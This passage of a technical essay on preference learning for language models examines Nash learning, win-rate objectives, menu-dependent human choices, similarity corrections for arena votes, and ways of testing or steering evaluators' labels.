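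The original proof assumed that every ranking was equally likely. In the newer version, Liu and colleagues let some responses be more popular than others. Each person builds a ranking by applying Luce's rule repeatedly, as in the Plackett-Luce model. Across a whole population, these rankings produce win rates that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the population has no majority cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from having few evaluators. If two-thirds of a population prefer one response to another, a majority of a random panel of three will prefer the less popular response 26% of the time. With 101 people, the chance is well under 0.1%. The theorem therefore shows that a small panel's votes probably contain cycles, but this is only weak evidence of cycles in the public's preferences. Cycles that persist in a large population require structured disagreement, as among Ana, Bob and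 Carla.

Even when preferences form a cycle, the Nash policy may always give the same response. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth. They prove that, apart from ties, the Nash policy mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others. With three evaluators, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of responses n grows. With an even number of evaluators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

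Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences, while fully optimised RLHF tends to collapse to one response. But if there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives A, as ordinary reward maximisation does. It also always gives the same response when there are more than two, if the Bradley-Terry model holds and one response is best. In these cases, any variety must come from the penalty. If 60% of people prefer A and the starting model gives A and B equally often, a penalty weight τ of 0.1 makes the policy give A 73% of the time. That frequency depends on the τ the developer chooses, much as it depends on β in RLHF.

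### Is win rate the right goal?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that pairwise labels support only one kind of measure of a policy's quality, one that meets two conditions. First, if two policies each always give a single response to a single prompt, the measure must increase with the probability that evaluators prefer the first policy's response. Second, a mixture of two policies must have the corresponding average of their values, with similar conditions for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. The only measures that meet these conditions are averages of h(P(y ≻ y′ | x)), where h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the measure is the ordinary win rate. If h converts the probability to log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the measure is the average reward minus a constant, so RLHF also maximises a form of win rate.

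The argument depends on the condition about mixtures, which assumes that users have no taste for variety. In the example of daily jokes, telling only the pun gave the user a satisfaction of 0, and telling only the riddle gave her −0.2. The condition requires an even mix to give her the average, −0.1, but the mix gave her 0.4.

Win rate also depends on the opponent. Suppose the starting model gives the three birthday messages equally often. A policy that always gives B beats it 60% of the time, while one that always gives A beats it only 55% of the time, even though A beats B. A developer who reports win rates against a fixed baseline would choose B, but the Nash policy would be A. Zhang and Ranganath prove that this conflict can't arise if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because the same policy is then best against every opponent. They also question whether one policy's gain should always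 be the other's loss, as in Nash learning. Another choice of h, such as the logarithm, gives a different game.

Win rates between policies can form a cycle even if everyone agrees on how to rank the responses. Munos and colleagues borrow an example from dice. Number nine responses from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and suppose evaluators always choose the better one. One policy gives responses 2, 4 and 9 equally often, another gives 1, 6 and 8, and a third gives 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. None of the three is best on win rate, although a policy that always gave response 9 would beat them all.

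Average reward and win rate can also rank policies differently when the Bradley-Terry model is true. In another example from Munos and colleagues, a poor response scores 0, a decent one 0.69 and an excellent one 2.20. A policy that gives the poor response two-thirds of the time and the excellent one otherwise has an average score of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 of a policy that always gives the decent response. But the policy that always gives the decent response wins 50.5% of comparisons between the two. A policy that always gave the excellent response would do best on both measures. The difference matters when a penalty keeps the policy close to a starting model that often gives the poor response.

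### What general preference models gain in practice

Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two public datasets. A separate judge model supplied the labels, so the researchers knew the true preference probabilities. They trained policies to beat the starting model, using three sources for these probabilities and 12 combinations of h and penalty for each source.

| Source of preference probabilities | Best win rate, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Best win rate, OpenAssistant data |
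|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Pairwise preference model | 69.9% | 65.1% |
| The judge itself | 68.4% | 66.7% |

On the Anthropic data, the pairwise model predicted the judge's labels more accurately than the reward model (85% against 81%), but the policies trained with it did no better. Even perfect knowledge of the judge's preferences didn't help. How well the optimisation worked mattered far more. With the reward model on the Anthropic data, win rates ranged from 34% to 70% depending on h and the penalty, and a lower training loss generally went with a higher win rate.

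These policies played against a fixed opponent, so the experiment doesn't test Nash learning. It also doesn't show how often the judge's preferences formed cycles, where a pairwise model should help most. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues did train a policy towards the Nash equilibrium, using a small Llama model and a new algorithm, and it beat the untrained model 60.55% of the time. That shows the training improved the model, but it is little evidence about whether comparing policies works better than scoring responses.

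DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and it can learn to rank these pairs more accurately while making bad responses outside the set more common. The loss then improves while the win rate falls, so Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate rather than loss.

### What a pairwise comparison leaves out

Nash learning replaces r(x, y) with a function of the prompt and two responses. This function can represent cyclic preferences and effects specific to a pair, such as A seeming better when shown next to B. But it can't represent how a third response would change the choice. A tool that shows customer-service agents three suggested replies could therefore favour replies that win in pairs but that agents seldom choose from all three.

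The preference model also has no input for what the evaluator read earlier. If that reading reverses her preference between A and B, pooling her labels from before and after the change makes a preference model inaccurate, just as it does a reward model.

The policy's own distribution does affect the game, because a response's win rate depends on what the opponent usually gives. When preferences form a cycle, a response that the policy gives too often is easy to beat. The preference between any two responses stays fixed, although this effect can look like a penalty for repetition. With the first batch of labels in the daily joke example, the Nash policy without a penalty would therefore tell the pun every day, just as the reward-maximising policy does.

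## What can be done when labels depend on the alternatives?

An ordinary set of labels usually doesn't show whether the alternatives mattered, because evaluators rarely judge the same two responses alongside different sets of other responses. To find out, a developer has to vary those other responses deliberately.

### Testing the labels

The most direct test is the controlled experiment described earlier. Everyone picks the best of three responses to the same prompt: A, B and a third, which is C for a random half of the evaluators and D for the rest. Under IIA, the share who pick A, among those who pick A or B, should be the same in both groups. Suppose the developer wants to tell a share of 60% from a share of 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

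n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

labels. Choices of C or D don't count towards this total, so if a third of evaluators pick the third response, each group needs about 2,300 people. At that price, most developers would have to pool prompts and compare choices within each one.

The developer also needs to choose a particular effect to test for. Ten responses form 1,013 different menus of two or more. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that any general test of IIA with a low worst-case error needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of alternatives. Testing for one suspected effect takes far fewer samples. To test for vote splitting, C can be a near-copy of A, and D an unrelated response of about the same quality as C. To test for the attraction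 effect, C can be an obviously worse version of A. The near-copy should lower A's share and the worse version should raise it, so a developer who combined the two tests might find no effect.

A different design tests whether the responses evaluators read earlier affect their labels. The developer keeps a fixed set of pairs and has evaluators label them again each time the policy changes. If the win rates move, something outside the pairs has changed, but it could be the staff or the instructions rather than what evaluators have been reading. To isolate the effect of reading, the developer can randomly assign some evaluators to start the session with responses from the old policy and others with responses from the new one, then have everyone label the fixed pairs. The same 1,530 labels per group would be enough, perhaps as ten labels on each of 153 pairs.

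The pairs should all test the same prediction, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. For instance, if the new policy's responses vary more in detail, the range account predicts that a given difference in detail will seem smaller. Each pair should then contain a more detailed response and a more readable one, and the developer should count how often people choose the more detailed one.

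Developers who already have repeated labels on the same items can compare head-to-head results with those implied by shared opponents. If A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. The difference of 0.44 implies that A beats B 61% of the time. Bakshi and colleagues' Arena analysis used only pairs with at least three shared opponents and gave more weight to the more precise comparisons. In one case, a preview version of the model Yi-Large had a 55% chance of beating its sibling based on the scores, but won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

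This check needs a lot of data too. With one shared opponent and 500 labels on each of the three pairs, the standard error of the gap is 0.16 in log-odds, so A would have to win about 68% of its comparisons with B before the difference from 61% could be distinguished from noise. Hidden context could cause a failure just as similarity could.

### Labelling the comparison that matters

If a developer only wants to know whether a new version of a model beats the old one, the simplest remedy is to have people compare those two. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision for 66 pairs of related models, using the multipliers they had estimated from Arena votes. The table shows the typical error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

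| Votes on the new version | Against other models, plain scores | Against other models, corrected scores | All against the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes reduce the error to three points. The simulation assumes the multipliers are exactly right, so it understates the error in the corrected scores, but direct votes don't depend on any multiplier. However, they don't help with the main purpose of a reward model, which is to score responses that nobody has judged.

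### Correcting for similarity

The corrected scores in the table come from a nested logit, a standard extension of Luce's rule. It sorts options into groups, called nests, and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. When two options from one nest compete,

log-odds of i over j = (s_i − s_j) / λ.

If λ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The multiplier of 1.37 for versions of one model corresponds to a λ of 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues group versions into generations and generations into labs. Their correction adds a multiplier and a tendency to tie for each of the three relations, six parameters in total. Other variants use four to six parameters and can replace the family labels with measured similarity between the answers.

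On held-out 2024 votes, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. The multipliers cut that error to about 4%. The correction also predicted votes better overall, but nearly all of that gain came from letting related models tie more often. The leaderboard barely changed. The largest shift was eight Elo points, or about one percentage point of win rate, and no two sibling models swapped places.

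The benefit for new models is unproven. When Bakshi and colleagues froze the multipliers from the 2024 votes and applied them to the 2025 release, they couldn't distinguish the gain in predicting winners from zero. The frozen multipliers tended to overcorrect, and in one test on newer 2024 models they raised the typical error in win rates from 2.2 to 2.8 points. A version based on the similarity of the answers reduced the error in 2025 from 3.1 to 2.8 points, but its gain in predicting winners was also uncertain. The potential gain is small anyway, because related models are usually about 0.5 apart in log-odds, and at that distance a 10% steeper slope changes the win rate by about one percentage point.

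More flexible models, in which the special pairs had to be inferred from the votes alone, gained almost nothing overall and did worse than plain scores on pairs that weren't in their training data. So the useful addition was outside information about which models were related. A reward model could similarly use a record of which policy produced each response, with a separate multiplier for two samples from the same policy. The evidence from summaries doesn't show whether that multiplier would differ from 1.

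A developer who doesn't want to define the groups in advance can collect best-of-three choices and use them to estimate the correlations between options, with an efficient estimator from Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. Asking the model for varied candidates would leave fewer near-copies to correct for.

### Modelling the menu

A nested logit handles only similarity. Zhang and colleagues' menu notation can also express decoy and compromise effects, and they built DeepHalo to learn those terms from data. It turns each option's features into a vector, averages the vectors of everything on the menu into a summary, and uses the summary to adjust each option's vector. One round lets each of the other options affect an option's utility separately. A second round adds effects that depend on two other options together, as the compromise effect does. The developer limits how complicated the effects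 can be by setting the number of rounds. On a dataset of shopping trips around San Francisco, a model limited to effects involving at most two other options fitted people's choices almost as well as one with no limit.

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the option people chose, so lower is better. In a dataset of 81,086 travel choices in London, DeepHalo had a log loss of 0.643 on test data, against 0.864 for Luce's rule with a simple linear score. But RUMnet, a neural model without menu terms, reached 0.683, so most of the improvement came from a more flexible score. The remaining difference of 0.04 means that DeepHalo gave the chosen option about 4% more probability than RUMnet did. On hotel searches from Expedia, DeepHalo's advantage over the best model without menu terms was about 5%. Other differences between the networks may explain part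 of these gaps.

The options in these datasets had prices, travel times and star ratings as features. Nobody has shown a similar gain on long texts, although a developer could use a language model's internal representation of each response as its features. Collecting the labels would be harder, because the developer has to record every response on every menu and vary the menus enough for the model to learn from them. DeepHalo would be another pairwise preference model if it were trained only on pairs.

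Bower and Balzano's model can be fitted to pairwise comparisons alone. It uses a linear score with one weight per feature, and applies their account of salient features by treating the smaller differences in each pair as zero. The developer chooses how many features to count in each pair by checking predictions on separate data. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression, which takes much less computation than fitting the other models with context effects.

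A model that does not always count every feature was trained on 5,150 judgments about which of two legislative districts was more compact. Its rankings of larger sets of districts were then compared with people's rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages zero for unrelated ones. The model beat a version that always counts every feature on six of seven test sets. It scored 0.48 against the other version's 0.20 on one of those six, and 0.14 against 0.20 on the set where it lost. On judgments about shoes, such as which of two looked sportier, the models were about equally accurate.

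The district data also include twenty pairs of districts that appeared both in two-way comparisons and in larger rankings. For four of those pairs, the majority's ordering reversed between the two. This is a little direct evidence that the menu matters, though some of the reversals may be chance. The main obstacle to using this model on text is that it needs a list of features that evaluators notice. Length and the number of factual errors might qualify, but the thousands of numbers inside a reward model probably don't.

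### Changing how people choose

A developer can try to make people's choices fit the preference model, rather than changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game on a grid. They taught participants how the game awards points, then asked them to choose between two short paths at a time.

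People might compare paths by the points collected along the way, or by how far the moves fall short of the best possible ones. The two rules rank paths differently if, for example, one path picks up a coin while heading away from the goal. The researchers tried to steer participants towards each rule in three ways: showing the relevant number beside each path, training people to calculate it, and changing the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

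| Intervention | Rule | People per group | Did labels fit the rule better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Points | 39 to 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Best play | 42 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Best play | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Points | 10 | Yes | Yes |
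| Training, then a different game | Best play | 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Points | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Best play | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Changing the question takes little effort, but the effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to promote a third rule significantly shifted choices towards the best-play rule instead. The row where the learned reward got worse matters more, because there a good fit between labels and model didn't guarantee a good reward. Participants who had learned to count points gave labels that fitted the points rule better than the control group's did, yet the resulting rewards led to worse play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards under that rule.

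Participants always saw two paths, so the experiments don't show that training or wording can remove menu dependence. The same approach might still work for text. For example, instructions could tell evaluators to judge each response against a written standard before comparing it with the others. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which compares six rating and ranking interfaces with 360 participants, argues that measuring preferences is an interface design problem before it is a modelling problem.

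Such interventions may change the preference they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they alter only how people express their preferences, which is plausible in their game because they had told everyone what was worth points. Evaluators of chatbot answers have no such scoring rule. If training makes an evaluator stop choosing longer answers, it may have removed a distraction or replaced her taste with the developer's, and her labels would become more consistent either way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest a reason for changing people's answers that is unrelated to finding out what they want: developers may want choices to follow a particular model because it makes the algorithms simpler, even if another model describes people better.

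The objection has less force where the evaluator had no settled preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), labels range from expressions of stable preferences, through weak preferences that the task itself helps to form, to answers with no preference behind them. Every interface has some influence on the weak preferences, including the one the developer started with, so it is hard to call any interface neutral, though some are still better than others. Rotating the order of the responses or adding a button for ties leaves the evaluator to decide what matters. A developer who instead tells evaluators what to value should check the result against something other than their labels, such as whether users who weren't given those instructions are happier with the new policy.

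### Which menu should count?

A good menu-dependent model can predict how often people will choose a response from any menu. But training a policy requires a single reward for each response, and a chatbot usually shows its user only one response, so the developer has to decide which menu the reward should refer to.

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which this is less of a problem. Preferences are context-independent in the paper's sense if ranking every possible response and then deleting all but a few leaves an order with the same distribution as the rankings people give when they see only those few. A population of people with fixed rankings meets this condition, even if their votes split between near-copies. If they rank every response on a menu, the majority preference between any two responses is the same whatever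 else is on the menu. The problem is greater when seeing a third response changes how someone ranks the other two.

One option is to compare every response with a fixed reference set. The developer adds each candidate to the same few responses and uses the log-odds of choosing it over one of them as its score. Each response then has a single score that can be compared across rounds of training. But the ranking may depend on the set. In the birthday example, B scores higher than A if the reference is the clumsy message C, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 55% of the time. If the reference is B itself, A scores higher. A fixed set also becomes less informative as the policy improves, because nearly every new response will beat it.

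Another option is to use the policy's current outputs as the menu, which keeps the comparison challenging. The rewards then change with the policy, as they do in Nash learning, and near-copies can distort them. Suppose 60% of people want long answers and 40% want short ones, and each person picks at random among the answers of the kind they want, or among all of them if that kind is missing. The reward for an answer is its chance of being the favourite on a menu with three other samples from the policy. If the policy gives long answers 80% of the time, a long answer wins 24% of the time and a short one 30%, because the long answers split their votes. Without a penalty, gradual training would settle at about 68% long answers. A user who sees one answer would then get the kind she wants 54% of the time, compared with 60% if the policy always gave long ones. The policy would be more varied although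 nobody had asked for variety. (Someone who does want variety would have to say so by comparing groups of responses.)

The policy's own outputs are a sensible reference when the product shows users several of them, as a tool that suggests replies does. For a chatbot, judging each response alone is closer to what the user sees, but we can't recover that judgment from choices between responses. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example in which Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly until Pepsi arrives, after which 7-Up keeps 50% and Coke falls to 1%. The shares don't show whether Pepsi made Coke less attractive or 7-Up more attractive.

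The developer could ask evaluators to accept or reject a single response instead of choosing between responses. But people who see only one answer may miss what it lacks, as with the polished tax answer that leaves out five deductions. This hardly matters for a joke or a greeting, and judging the response alone seems right there. An omission in tax advice hurts the user even if she doesn't notice it, so comparing the answer with a more complete one is a better guide.

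The opposite of judging a response alone is ranking all the items with every one in view, which is how Bower and Balzano define the true ranking they assume. That might work for a handful of districts, but nobody can read every possible answer to a prompt.

Developers can also collect more than one kind of judgment. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a labelling system for AI search in which annotators first score each response separately on factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the responses side by side for overall preference. The separate scores act as minimum requirements, so a response that invents a source can't compensate by being better written than the alternatives.
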